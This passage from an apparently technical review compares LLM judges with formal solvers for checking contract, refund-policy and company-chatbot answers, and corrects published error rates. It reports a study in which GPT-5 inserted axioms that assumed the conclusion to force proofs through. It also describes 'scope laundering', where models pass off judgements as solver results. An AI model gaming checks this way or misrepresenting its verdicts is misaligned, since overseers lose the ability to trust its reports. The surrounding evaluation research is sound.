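The researchers conclude that formal structure improves accuracy, but the gain is large only for Claude. Z3 beat the plain judge only with Claude, and DeepSeek and GPT-OSS did best as plain judges.

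The structured judge did worse than the plain one for all five models. The translation prompt is a likely reason, because it instructs the model to write out a contract's background assumptions, which the plain prompt forbids. With the structured prompt, every model labelled more neutral items as entailed and more as contradicted. Borrowing a translation prompt to make a judge more rigorous may therefore make it more permissive.

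### Assumptions that judges add and solvers lack

Judges and solvers mostly made opposite mistakes. The percentages in this table are shares of all items, not of the neutral or entailed ones alone.

| Model | Neutral called entailed, plain judge | Neutral called entailed, Z3 | Entailed called neutral, plain judge | Entailed called neutral, Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.3% | 3.9% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
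| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12.1% | 1.1% | 9.8% | 21.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.4% | 8.2% | 6.5% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 25.9% | 12.6% | 1.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4% | 11.3% | 4.2% | 27.3% |

About 48% of the items are neutral, and Claude's plain judge wrongly accepted around 42% of the neutral ones. With Z3, the figure was around 8%. Both methods rarely confused entailed items with contradicted ones, so the difficulty lies in deciding whether the clause contains enough information to settle the question.

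For Claude, using the Z3 solver greatly reduced false approvals with almost no increase in false rejections. If a company approved only answers judged "entailed", the plain judge would falsely approve 20.6% of all items and falsely reject 5.0%. With Z3, those rates would be 4.1% and 5.4%. This is a better result than in the government-rules test, where much of the solver's advantage came from approving fewer answers.

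But the published figures for Claude and Z3 are inconsistent. The listed errors add up to 12.0%, while an accuracy of 74.5% implies 25.5%. If all the missing errors were false approvals, the solver's false approval rate would be 17.6%, only slightly better than the plain judge's. The researchers also give 25.5% as the rate of errors in Claude's code, so they may have confused the two error rates. In that case, the solver's real accuracy would be 88%.

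Using the solver hurt the other models more. At most 263 of the 610 items are entailed, and DeepSeek's translations led Z3 to label about 131 of those neutral. DeepSeek with Z3 therefore missed at least half of the supported statements, not counting cases where the code didn't work.

The clause about the purpose of disclosure shows how these errors arise. An LLM judge trained on many agreements that name a permitted purpose may treat the purpose of the disclosure and the stated purpose as the same. A translation into logic may represent them separately. Unless a formula links them, Z3 can find a case in which they differ, so it returns "neutral".

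Language models can often predict a contract's missing terms from what contracts usually contain. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) tested six models on 119 recent contracts, each with one clause hidden, and the models recovered the clause 87% of the time. They did best on standard documents such as promissory notes (98%) and worst on negotiated terms such as indemnification (61%), a promise to cover another party's losses. This ability helps with drafting, but a judge that silently fills a gap with the usual term can approve an answer that the contract doesn't support. The risk is greatest when the parties have agreed on something unusual.

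A model that translates a contract for a solver can add assumptions, which the solver itself can't do. In another example from *Know Your Limits*, a clause requires each party to return materials on request. The translation also included permissions and obligations that survive the end of the agreement, neither of which is in the clause. Z3 treats such additions as facts. The same can happen on a larger scale when a model translates an entire policy.

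Even the strict labels rest on a few assumptions about language that are hard to avoid, and a solver can use them only if they are written out. For example, the annotation guideline says that "must disclose" entails "may disclose", which seems obvious. But if a translation treats the duty and the permission as two unrelated properties, Z3 can't derive the permission from the duty unless someone adds a rule that whatever a party must do, it may do.

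### Verdicts that only look formal

Claude scored best when it translated the text and then judged the translation itself. Its answers can look like a solver's output, but they often differed from what Z3 returned for the same translation. The researchers use the term "scope laundering" for cases where a model reports "entailed" or "contradicted" as if it had run the logic, but the solver returns "neutral". The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, though Qwen's rate was 28.6% when invalid inputs were excluded.

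The set-up makes this more likely, since it apparently asks for a solver's verdict without giving the model a solver to run. The model's verdict isn't always worse than a solver's. If a translation uses one term for "return" and another for "hand back", with no formula to link them, Z3 will return "neutral". A model that reads the terms will probably treat them as synonyms and may give the right label. This may be why Claude's own verdicts were right more often than the solver's. But these verdicts are still judgements, and a company would mislead customers or auditors by presenting them as proofs.

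A rarer failure goes the other way: Z3 correctly finds an item entailed or contradicted, but the model misses it. The researchers call this "implicit constraint blindness" and found it in 0.7% of cases for GPT-OSS and up to 4.4% for Claude. It tends to happen when a general rule takes an indirect form. For example, the formula

¬∃x (Recipient(x) ∧ MayDisclose(x))

reads "there is no recipient who may disclose". It therefore forbids disclosure by every recipient, although the word "every" doesn't appear in it. A solver applies the rule to any recipient, while a model can overlook it.

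The third failure is faulty code. To use Z3, the models had to write Python programs, and they often mixed up types, for example by using a piece of text where the solver expected a category of objects. The researchers sent error messages back to the model up to three times. After that, they marked a program as invalid if it still failed or if its premises contradicted each other, because contradictory premises entail every statement and any conclusion would pass the check. Claude had no invalid programs, GPT-OSS had 6.1%, Qwen 15.6%, DeepSeek 23.6% and Llama 28.7%.

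Invalid programs count as wrong answers, but they explain only part of the solver's low scores. Excluding them raises accuracy to about 64% for GPT-OSS, 59% for DeepSeek and 57% for Qwen, which is still lower than the same models score as plain judges. A program that won't run is also a fairly safe failure for a company that approves only proven answers, because it leads to a rejection.

Models seem to be more careful when a program checks their logic. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to translate and prove 303 short logic problems in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. When the models wrote the translation and proof together, they answered "uncertain" in 27% to 43% of cases, and 94% to 98% of their definite answers were right. The researchers found no systematic attempts to force a proof through, even when the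 prompts encouraged it.

Matters got worse when Kim and colleagues separated the two steps, fixing the translation before asking for a proof. In 107 of 909 attempts, GPT-5 added an axiom, an extra statement that the proof takes as given. Of the 105 additions that the researchers classified with an LLM judge, 59 assumed the conclusion. These additions tended to follow failed proof attempts. A developer can catch them by comparing the axioms before and after the proof.

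DeepSeek-R1 almost never added axioms, but it sometimes mistranslated the premises, and the comparison does not detect those errors. In one problem, the model translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. The LLM judge that checked the translation missed the mistake.

### What a lawyer would accept

Lawyers regularly draw conclusions that formal logic doesn't support. For example, they assume that a contractual duty excludes illegal acts even if the contract doesn't say so. Wang and Gilpin (2026), who both worked on the relabelling, say in a companion paper, *Bridging Legal Interpretation and Formal Logic*, that the original labels were not errors. They regard legal interpretation and formal logic as different modes of reasoning. On that view, a judge that accepts a reasonable legal inference has made an "error" only because the researchers chose the strict standard.

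The published counts limit how much the choice of standard can explain. Claude's plain judge called about 124 neutral items entailed. The original annotators had also marked at most 71 of these as entailed, so at least 53 are wrong by both sets of labels. If the percentages refer to 500 items instead of 610, that minimum falls to about 30. For Llama, at least 114 of about 185 are wrong by both sets, but for DeepSeek the minimum is only 3 of 74. The choice of standard could therefore account for nearly all of DeepSeek's false approvals, but only some of Claude's and less than half of Llama's.

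The original labels are also weak evidence of what lawyers accept. Wang and Gilpin attribute them to legally trained annotators, but Koreeda and Manning describe a computational linguist working with two crowd workers. Paralegals reviewed the 17 statements but not the labels. The 71 changed items show that careful readers infer more than strict logic allows. A lawyer might accept some of those inferences and reject others.

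Newer models still read too much into contracts when the original, looser labels are the standard. On the 93 contracts that Zhang, Chen and colleagues added to their voting study, the four models made 42 errors that recurred in all twelve runs. In 28 of these, the original label was "not mentioned", but the model called the statement entailed (18 cases) or contradicted (10 cases). Only two went the other way, with a model failing to find something that the contract settled. For Claude Sonnet 5, four of the six recurring errors were unmentioned statements that it called entailed. The 42 errors may count some statements more than once, because several models may have failed on the same one, but the older judges erred in the same direction.

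Overall accuracy is higher on the original labels than on the strict ones. On the full test set of 123 contracts, Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured 82.4% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 81.8% for GPT-6 Astra. *Breaking Bureaucracy* (Baratov, van Stein and Verberne, 2026) reports 81.2% for Gemma-4 26B, an open-weight model that can run on an ordinary consumer computer. On the strict labels, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 63.1% as a plain judge. The tests also differ in their models, texts and statements, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the stricter standard alone.

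A small model from 2021 still beats these newer ones on the original labels. Baratov and colleagues retrained Koreeda and Manning's model on the labelled contracts, and it reached 86.9%. It probably learned how the annotators treated each of the 17 statements, information an untrained judge lacks. Koreeda and Manning had run a similar test, replacing each statement with a meaningless symbol so that their model could learn what to look for only from labelled examples, and accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 84.9%. A company that wants a judge to apply the company's own reading of a contract may therefore do better to give it labelled examples than to tell it in general terms to be strict.

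When checking answers, whether an assumption could be false matters more than whether it is unstated. Speech can disclose information under any contract, so a judge that assumes this does no harm, and a solver that rejects it is a nuisance. An agreement may or may not include the purpose of a disclosure, so a judge that assumes it does will be right about some contracts and wrong about others, and its verdicts won't show which contracts it got wrong.

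Wang and Gilpin propose asking a lawyer about such assumptions. When the solver returns "neutral", it would look for the smallest set of extra premises that would make the statement entailed or contradicted. The lawyer would then say whether contract law or the context supplies them. If so, the statement can be treated as entailed or contradicted; otherwise, the contract leaves the matter open. A long or complicated list of missing premises would also suggest that the case is hard to interpret.

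A language model could generate the missing premises. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) describes a system for arguments that leave a premise unstated. A language model writes the premise out as a sentence, other software translates it into logic, and a solver checks whether the conclusion now follows. The model may still generate a false premise, but a reviewer can see it and reject it. In the example about the purpose of disclosure, the reviewer would only have to check whether the agreement states the purpose.

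## An airline refund policy: errors made when rules become logic

Four of the five models translated the individual contract clauses so poorly that adding a solver made their verdicts worse. To check refund answers, an airline has to translate a whole policy, in which an exception in one section can limit a rule in another. Bayless and colleagues tried this with the customer service policy of Ryanair, an Irish airline. They compared the rules that ARc, the AWS checker, extracted on its own with a version that people had corrected.

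### What human review changed

The test has 62 items. About a third are sentences copied from the policy, about a third are questions and answers written by a language model, and the rest are questions and answers written by three people. The researchers decided by hand which answers the policy supports.

| Rules | Unsupported answers accepted (of 18) | Supported answers accepted (of 44) | Soundness rate | Recall |
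|---|---|---|---|---|
| As ARc extracted them | 2 | 11 | 96.8% | 25.0% |
| After human review | 0 | 20 | 100% | 45.5% |

The rise to 100% comes from eliminating just two false approvals. With 18 unsupported answers, a checker that wrongly accepts 15% of them would have about a one in twenty chance of accepting none. The reviewers also ran some of the tests while they were correcting the rules. They kept about a third of the items aside, roughly 21, but perhaps six of those are unsupported answers, which is far too few to establish a low error rate.

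The gain in recall is more convincing, since ARc accepted nine more supported answers. But it still rejected 24 of the 44, and the review took several person-hours for one policy.

ARc uses fixed templates to put the rules into structured English for reviewers, because a language model might misstate them. Reviewers can also write test questions. If a question gets the wrong verdict, the error may be in the rules or in the translation of the question. The solver can help tell which by generating cases directly from the rules. These cases need no translation, so any wrong result must come from the rules.

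### A rule and its exception

The Ryanair policy begins with a general rule that passengers get no refund if their flight operated and they didn't travel. Later sections list special cases, such as passengers whom the airline refused to let on board. With shortened names, ARc's rules were

flightOperated ∧ ¬travelled → ¬refund

deniedBoarding → refund

In one test, a passenger was denied boarding on a flight that operated, and the answer being checked, that the passenger can get a refund, was correct. But the first rule denies this passenger a refund and the second grants one, so ARc returned "impossible" and rejected the answer, as it would have rejected the opposite answer.

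Each formula is a fair translation of its own sentence. People reading the policy understand that the special case overrides the general rule, but the logic ARc uses has no such convention. The exception has to go into the general rule:

flightOperated ∧ ¬travelled ∧ ¬deniedBoarding → ¬refund

The same goes for every other special case in the policy. ARc translates the text passage by passage, so it can easily miss an exception several pages away. Bayless and colleagues ran into this problem repeatedly.

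With an "impossible" verdict, a reviewer can at least see which two rules conflict. Other questions can hide the conflict. Suppose an answer claims that a passenger who was denied boarding on a flight that operated must have travelled. This false claim follows from the uncorrected rules, because for such a passenger both rules can be true only if the passenger travelled. Conflicting rules can therefore cause false approvals as well as false rejections. Checking whether all the rules can be true together also misses the problem, because they can be as long as nobody is denied boarding and left behind. A reviewer needs test questions that combine these conditions.

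A missing rule is more dangerous because it creates no conflict. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* gives the example of a leave policy whose only relevant rule grants parental leave after six months of service. The company means to exclude part-time staff, but no rule does so. The checker therefore approves the answer that a part-time employee with eight months of service qualifies, since this follows correctly from the rules it has.

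### Questions only the airline can settle

According to the Ryanair policy, passengers "may be entitled for a refund" if their departure is at least five hours late. The policy doesn't specify whether this includes passengers who waited and then flew. In other cases it makes clear that a refund is only for those who didn't travel. The clause could mean either of these:

delay ≥ 5 → refund

delay ≥ 5 ∧ ¬travelled → refund

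Suppose a chatbot promises a refund to someone who waited six hours and then flew. The answer is valid under the first formula. The second formula doesn't cover this passenger, so unless another rule does, the answer is only satisfiable and ARc rejects it. The policy also doesn't specify what happens when someone dies on the day of travel rather than before it.

Bayless and colleagues argue that only people with the authority to interpret the policy can settle such questions. The same ambiguity affects an LLM judge, but it may pick a reading without stating it and pick another on the next run. With a formal checker, the airline can see the reading in the rules and change it. Some text is too vague to translate into logic, though. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* gives the example "Refunds are handled on a case-by-case basis."

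### Longer policies and harder sentences

Several hours of review may be reasonable for one refund policy, but longer documents take more work. ARc extracted 1,467 rules from 274 pages, or about five per page. At two minutes a rule, reading them once would take about 49 hours. The rules also form more than a million pairs, any of which could conflict. A solver can search for conflicts, but a person has to decide which rule takes precedence.

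AWS limits each document to 50,000 characters, so a customer would have to split a document of that length into about eleven parts and merge the results. Each additional split can separate a rule from its exception.

Bayless and colleagues list the kinds of text that ARc finds hard to translate: tables of numbers, cross-references, unstated assumptions, ambiguous pronouns, nested clauses and negations, and conditions or time limits whose scope is unclear. AWS advises customers to turn complex tables into plain sentences, and suggests having a language model first rewrite legal prose as if-then rules. This rewriting may help, but it adds another step where an exception can be lost, and AWS warns in its *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* that it is "not a substitute for human review".

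Even with correct rules, a model can mistranslate the answer. In an example from AWS, "2 years" of service becomes 2 months instead of 24. That would probably lead to a false rejection, since leave rules usually set a minimum. When a rule sets a maximum, the same kind of error could lead to a false approval. For example, if "two months ago" becomes two days, a late return would seem on time. Variable names can also cause errors. With a name like *timelyReportingNotFeasible*, saying that timely reporting was feasible takes a double negative, and according to AWS, models often drop one of the negatives.

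In June 2026, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) introduced a tool that proposes changes to the rules until the customer's tests pass, though a person has to approve the changes. This saves work, but passing those tests is weak evidence that the rules will handle new questions correctly, as with a judge prompt tuned on its own test set. AWS also recommends checking a "fidelity report", which scores how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately. A solver can't compare a formula with prose, so these scores presumably depend on a language model as well.

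### The claim of "up to 99%"

AWS released ARc to customers in August 2025 with a post titled *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). In a shorter notice, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), the company claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". It made almost the same claim in June 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

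The research paper doesn't support that wording. In the 2025 test on government rules, ARc's strictest setting recognised only 15.6% of the correct responses and had an accuracy of 42.7%. Accepting every answer would have given an accuracy of 66.9%. The figure above 99% was the soundness rate. In the Ryanair test, accuracy was 61.3% even after the human review.

The claim came three months before the paper, so AWS may have based it on another test, and "up to" allows for a best case. But the launch post gives neither a test set nor a recall figure. AWS's later post on policy refinement limits the claim to "unambiguous translations", meaning those on which the translating models agree. The strictest setting already requires that agreement, yet 7.4% of its approvals in the government-rules test were wrong. The narrower claim can't be checked because the paper doesn't give the accuracy for all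 unambiguous translations.

AWS is more careful in its documentation than in its announcements, explaining that the translation step "may contain errors" and that only the solver's step is mathematically sound.

### Translating the rules back

Few companies can read every formula closely, so researchers have looked for ways to find the doubtful ones automatically. Amrollahi and colleagues tested their round-trip method on 227 rules from Texas law, 150 on traffic and 77 on wildlife. A model translated each rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, and a solver checked whether the two formulas were equivalent. If they weren't, an LLM judge decided which of the three steps had gone wrong, and the model redid that step and any later ones, for up to three rounds.

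| Translating model | Judge that located the error | Traffic rules that matched, before → after repair | Wildlife rules that matched, before → after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% → 85.3% | 62.3% → 85.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% → 82.7% | 67.1% → 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.3% → 90.7% | 67.1% → 94.7% |

The solver's comparison is exact, but the repairs depend on the judge. GPT-5.2 identified the first step as the source of the error in 83% of the rounds on traffic rules and 97% of those on wildlife. Its instructions were to check the steps in order and stop at the first fault. When the researchers repeated cases and asked it to consider all three steps together, it chose the first step in only 9% of the traffic cases and 16% of the wildlife cases. Claude's choices were spread more evenly across the steps, but a person who read 11 of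 its failed round trips agreed with it on only 7.

The rise in matches also overstates how much the rules improved. Claude traced the problem to the first translation in only 25% of the traffic rounds and 32% of the wildlife rounds. The other repairs changed the English version or the second formula, which exist only for the test, and left the formula that a company would use unchanged.

A match is still useful evidence. Amrollahi and colleagues used a small language model to compare each original rule with its back-translation. After repair, the model classified the two as unrelated or contradictory for about 15% of the matching rules and 31% of the others. One of the researchers read 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing the solver's results. Thirteen of the 14 that had matched were faithful to the rule, but so were 8 of the 11 that hadn't, and the remaining flaws were minor. It therefore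 makes sense to check mismatched formulas first, but not to discard them because of the mismatch alone.

Twenty-six of the rules remained wrong whichever repair method was used. Many of these had features common in refund policies, such as exceptions, combinations of "and" and "or", and thresholds that depend on another condition. The English version tended to restate an exception as a positive rule, and the next translation then reversed its meaning.

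The researchers also translated each rule separately, so their test would probably miss the Ryanair conflict. Each of the two Ryanair formulas matches its own sentence, and the error appears only when a solver combines them.

### Ordering translations by strength

Another way to test a translation is to compare it with other translations of the same rule. In *Safe Autoformalization*, a study from AWS, Acar and Goldweber (2026) had a language model write several candidate formulas and a solver rank them by strength. One formula is stronger than another if it entails the other but is not entailed by it.

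Which formula is safe depends on its use. A formula that a configuration has to satisfy should be strong enough to exclude every violation. If a checker instead relies on the formula as a fact, as ARc does with policy rules, the formula should be weak enough to follow from the text.

The first reading of the five-hour clause is stronger than the second, because it promises a refund to everyone the second covers and also to delayed passengers who flew. The choice between them depends only on whether the policy guarantees those passengers a refund. If that is unclear, the weaker formula is the safe choice, because with it ARc won't approve a promise that the airline may not have made.

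Acar and Goldweber's program moves from one candidate to the next in this way and asks a language model only about the difference between them. They proved that the chosen formula is safe, however poor the candidates, as long as the model never accepts a step it should reject. If the model wrongly rejects a step, the formula is still safe but more cautious than necessary. The proof doesn't show that the model's answers are right.

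One of their examples is a rule that every method (an operation that other programs can call) in a web service must have logging switched on. The model wrote ten candidates, which fell into four groups of equivalent formulas. The four candidates in the largest group accepted a service with no methods, since nothing in it lacks logging. The three in another group also required at least one method. AWS treats a service with no logging configured as a violation, so a majority vote would have picked an unsafe formula. The program kept the stronger formula from the group of three.

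The researchers tested 64 such rules. All the candidates were equivalent for 44 of them, so the choice mattered for only 20. To find out what each rule allows, the researchers deployed configurations that complied with it and others that violated it.

| Method of choosing | Right formula | Safe but too strict | Too weak | None chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering by strength | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
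| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Model picks the most consistent candidate | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Model rules on each candidate separately | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The last row used the same model as the first, so the narrower questions seem to explain the difference in their results. But all the candidates and verdicts came from Claude Opus 4.6, and a misreading shared by every candidate would go unnoticed. That could also have happened with some of the 44 rules the candidates agreed on.

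In a larger test of 152 statements, the same model reviewed the program's choices and flagged 13. The researchers read those 13 and found that the model had accepted a wrong step in 3 cases, and that none of the candidates was strong enough in the other 10. They count the 10 as abstentions, which makes at least 98% of the choices safe. But the program doesn't check its starting formulas, so in those 10 cases it had still chosen one that was too weak. Counting them gives 13 unsafe choices, or 8.6%, and there may be more, because nobody read the choices the model hadn't flagged.

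These results are for formulas that a configuration has to satisfy. A refund checker needs the opposite guarantee, that its rules promise no more than the policy does, and there is much less evidence for it. Acar and Goldweber used a solver to check the steps that the model had accepted in the 20 cases. The solver could decide 23 steps, of which 22 were right, but only eight checks bear on the guarantee that a refund checker needs.

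## Company chatbots: judging answers that fall under several policies

In the Ryanair policy, two correctly translated rules conflicted when one passenger fell under both. An LLM judge that checks a company's chatbot has a similar problem, because one customer request can fall under several policies and the judge has to work out what they allow together. In *Beyond Single-Policy* (June 2026), Liu, Hu and colleagues measured how well judges do this as part of COPAL, their automated test for company chatbots. They also had people label some of the answers, so it is possible to estimate how much the judge's errors distort COPAL's main result.

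### One request, two policies

Suppose one policy lets a food company's chatbot describe products, including ingredients and nutrition facts, and another forbids personal medical advice. A customer with diabetes asks for help choosing lunch. The chatbot should give the nutrition facts but not say which lunch is safe for this customer. COPAL counts a flat refusal as an error too, because it withholds information that the first policy allows.

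Judging whether an answer follows company policies differs from checking whether it is grounded in documents. The policies govern what the chatbot may say, so an answer can break them even if everything in it is true and well supported.

Liu and colleagues had people label 1,000 exchanges from one company's chatbots, and 476 of them fell under more than one policy. The chatbots got 29.0% of these wrong, compared with 9.4% of the 341 that fell under a single policy.

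For a controlled test, Liu and colleagues created 30 fictional companies with 882 policy rules in total. They followed the method of *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2025), which used GPT-4.1 to write policies for 300 business uses of chatbots. Nine models then acted as the fictional companies' chatbots and answered the same 900 questions.

### The handling contract

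A judge that receives all of a company's policies, about 29 rules on average, has to find the ones that apply, decide how they fit together and then check the answer. If its verdict is wrong, the error could come from any of these steps. COPAL does the first two steps in advance.

A language model first breaks the policies into rules with three parts: when the rule applies, which part of the answer it governs, and what it does (for example, permit, prohibit or require a check first). COPAL then looks for combinations of rules, nearly always two or three, that one realistic request could trigger together. GPT-5.5 writes questions for each combination, and each question comes with a "handling contract" that lists what the answer must include and avoid.

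Call the required items R, the forbidden items F, and whatever the judge finds in the answer H. The answer counts as an error if

R ⊄ H or F ∩ H ≠ ∅

The chatbot makes an error if its answer omits anything in R, the required content, or includes anything in F, the forbidden content. In the lunch example, R contains the nutrition facts and F contains advice about the customer's diabetes. A refusal fails because it omits the facts, and an answer that gives both the facts and the advice fails because it includes the advice. There is no partial credit, and the chatbot's error rate is the share of questions on which it makes an error.

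### What the contract changes

People labelled 200 of the chatbots' answers and found errors in 115. Liu and colleagues then compared several judges with these labels.

| Judge | Bad answers accepted (of 115) | Good answers rejected (of 85) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, full policies | 85 (73.9%) | 2 (2.4%) | 56.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, contract | 35 (30.4%) | 4 (4.7%) | 80.5% |
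| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32 (27.8%) | 2 (2.4%) | 83.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 (13.9%) | 10 (11.8%) | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19 (16.5%) | 19 (22.4%) | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 (0%) | 38 (44.7%) | 81.0% |

With the full policies, Gemini 3 Flash accepted almost three quarters of the bad answers. It agreed with people slightly less often than a judge that rejected everything, which would agree 57.5% of the time. The contract prevented 50 false approvals and added only two false rejections.

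Part of this gain may come from how the answers were labelled. The labellers probably used the same contracts, in which case the judge with the contract was given their standard, while the judge with the full policies had to infer it.

Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5 agreed with people about equally often but made opposite errors. GPT-5.5 caught every bad answer in the sample but also rejected nearly half of the good ones. A company that blocks doubtful answers before customers see them might prefer GPT-5.5 if it has enough staff to handle the rejected answers.

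*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) also found that giving a judge the whole policy text doesn't help much. It tested airline and retail chatbots that could change customers' bookings and orders. In 11 of 120 human-labelled conversations, the chatbot made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation that didn't qualify. GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now old judge, approved all 11 with or without the policy document. The strongest judge approved 6 of them without the document. With it, that judge caught all 11 but also rejected most of the conversations that the chatbot had handled correctly.

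A simple program caught all 11 using a single fact about each request, namely whether it should lead to any change. That fact came from the benchmark's answer key, so a company would have to supply it for each type of request. Like COPAL's contract, this fact settles in advance a question the judge would otherwise have to answer from the policy.

### Correcting the headline figure

In the main test, Gemini 3 Flash used the contracts to judge 8,100 answers and found errors in 33.1%. Liu and colleagues call this a conservative estimate because the judge misses bad answers far more often than it wrongly flags good ones. The audit can be used to estimate how much the 33.1% figure understates the error rate.

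Let θ be the true error rate. The judge flags 69.6% of the bad answers and 4.7% of the good ones, so the rate it reports should be

0.331 = 0.696 × θ + 0.047 × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (0.331 − 0.047) / (0.696 − 0.047) ≈ 0.44

This is the correction that Lee and colleagues apply to approval rates, applied here to error rates. If the audit's error rates hold for the whole test, the chatbots got about 44% of the questions wrong, not 33%. Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% interval of about 36% to 51%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 200 labelled answers, so judging more chatbot answers would hardly narrow the interval.

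Liu and colleagues also had all five judges rule on the nine chatbots' answers to 300 of the questions. The last column shows each judge's figure after correction for that judge's error rates in the audit.

| Judge | Errors found | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.6% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.2% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.1% | 54% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.7% | 45% |

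Before the correction, the judges' estimates differ by as much as 37 percentage points. Afterwards, four of the five are between 43% and 46%. This is good evidence that the correction works for the test as a whole. It doesn't validate the human labels, because all five corrections use the same 200, and any mistakes in them would affect every corrected estimate.

### When the correction misleads

The formula assumes that the judge misses the same share of bad answers, and wrongly flags the same share of good ones, in the whole test as in the audit. Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works when the proportion of bad answers differs between the audit and the whole test, while several alternatives become biased.

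How the audited answers were chosen matters too. Gemini 3 Flash flagged 42% of them. Given its results on the main test and the audit's equal mix of policy combinations, one would expect about 34%. A gap this large would arise by chance roughly one time in 40, so the researchers may have deliberately included more flagged answers. If they did, the safer assumption is that each verdict is right as often in the main test as in the audit. People found errors in 80 of the 84 answers that the judge flagged and in 35 of the 116 that it accepted. Applying those shares to the main test gives

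0.331 × 80/84 + 0.669 × 35/116 ≈ 0.52

The true error rate could therefore be about 52% rather than 44%. Either way, 33.1% is too low.

The judge's error rates from the audit clearly don't hold on easy questions. Liu and colleagues split the combined questions into simpler ones that each tested a single rule, and the judge flagged only 2.98% of the answers. That is below the 4.7% of good answers that it wrongly flags according to the audit, so the formula gives a negative error rate. The 4.7% comes from only four answers and may be too high by chance. But the judge flagged just 1.33% of the answers to control questions that involved several unrelated rules, so it must wrongly reject fewer good answers when the questions are easy.

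False flags matter most when real cases are rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports both raw and corrected rates for a judge that decides whether two reviews of a scientific paper make similar criticisms. The judge recognises 87.1% of similar pairs and wrongly flags 3.2% of the others as similar. Correcting for those errors lowers a raw rate of 5% to about 2%.

The correction is riskier for comparing chatbots than for estimating their average error rate. It divides by 0.649, which makes every difference between chatbots about one and a half times as large. GPT-5.5's error rate would rise from 15.9% to 17%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 49.3% to 69%. Widening the gap this way is justified only if the judge detects both models' errors equally well.

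Correcting a judge's verdicts with the same error rates for every model can make a comparison less accurate, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. On a set of biology questions, the model Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, because the judge was much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones than it was with Qwen's. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model and reporting them with confidence intervals. COPAL's audit has only 16 to 24 answers per chatbot, too few for that.

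The chatbots' ranking is more dependable than the size of the gaps between their scores. When Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, no chatbot moved more than one place in the ranking. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, the largest move was three places.

Some judges are too inaccurate for any correction to help. In *PROBE* (2026), a judge flagged violations in 77% of 207 cases, while people found them in 20%. It wrongly flagged 121 cases and missed 4 violations. With these error rates, the correction formula's denominator is only about 0.17, so a one-point change in the percentage of flagged cases moves the corrected rate by about six points.

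### What the chatbots got wrong

COPAL sorts its questions by how the policies interact. The averages here are the judge's uncorrected figures for the nine chatbots.

| Combination | What the chatbot should do | Average error rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope restriction | Answer the permitted part and leave out the forbidden part | 28% | 13–46% |
| Selective disclosure | Reveal some details of a record and withhold others | 34% | 13–51% |
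| Workflow transfer | Hand the request over and stop dealing with it | 34% | 17–53% |
| Prerequisite gating | Check a condition first, then help | 41% | 18–57% |

Prerequisite gating, where a chatbot must make a required check before helping, was the hardest combination for seven of the nine chatbots. In one case, a chatbot opened a traveller's itinerary and triggered a notification before verifying who was asking. Questions designed to tempt the chatbot into helping before it had made the check had the highest error rate, 55.2%. In most errors, the chatbot either included something forbidden or left out something required, but not both.

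These differences could be partly due to the judge missing more errors in some combinations than in others. To explain the whole gap between scope restriction and prerequisite gating, it would have to catch only about 47% of the errors in scope restriction, compared with 70% in prerequisite gating. That seems unlikely, but the published counts aren't broken down by combination.

The errors seem to come from conflicts between policies rather than from long questions or the number of rules. The error rate was about the same for the longest quarter of the questions (30.7%) as for the shortest (29.3%), and the control questions with unrelated rules caused almost no errors.

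COPAL selects questions that are likely to cause trouble, so neither 33% nor 44% estimates how often real customers get a bad answer. In a trial with two chatbots, the full method produced an error rate of 31.9%, compared with 10.7% when GPT-5.5 wrote questions for the same policy combinations without a particular mistake to aim for. For real customers, the 29.0% from the company's own traffic is a more useful estimate, and it needs no correction for judge error because people labelled the answers.

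Liu and colleagues also put 90 questions to three chatbots run by American cities, and the judge found errors in 44 of the answers. They wrote the contracts for these chatbots from public documents. A city may have given its chatbot different internal instructions, and some of the 44 answers may have followed those.

### Who writes the contract

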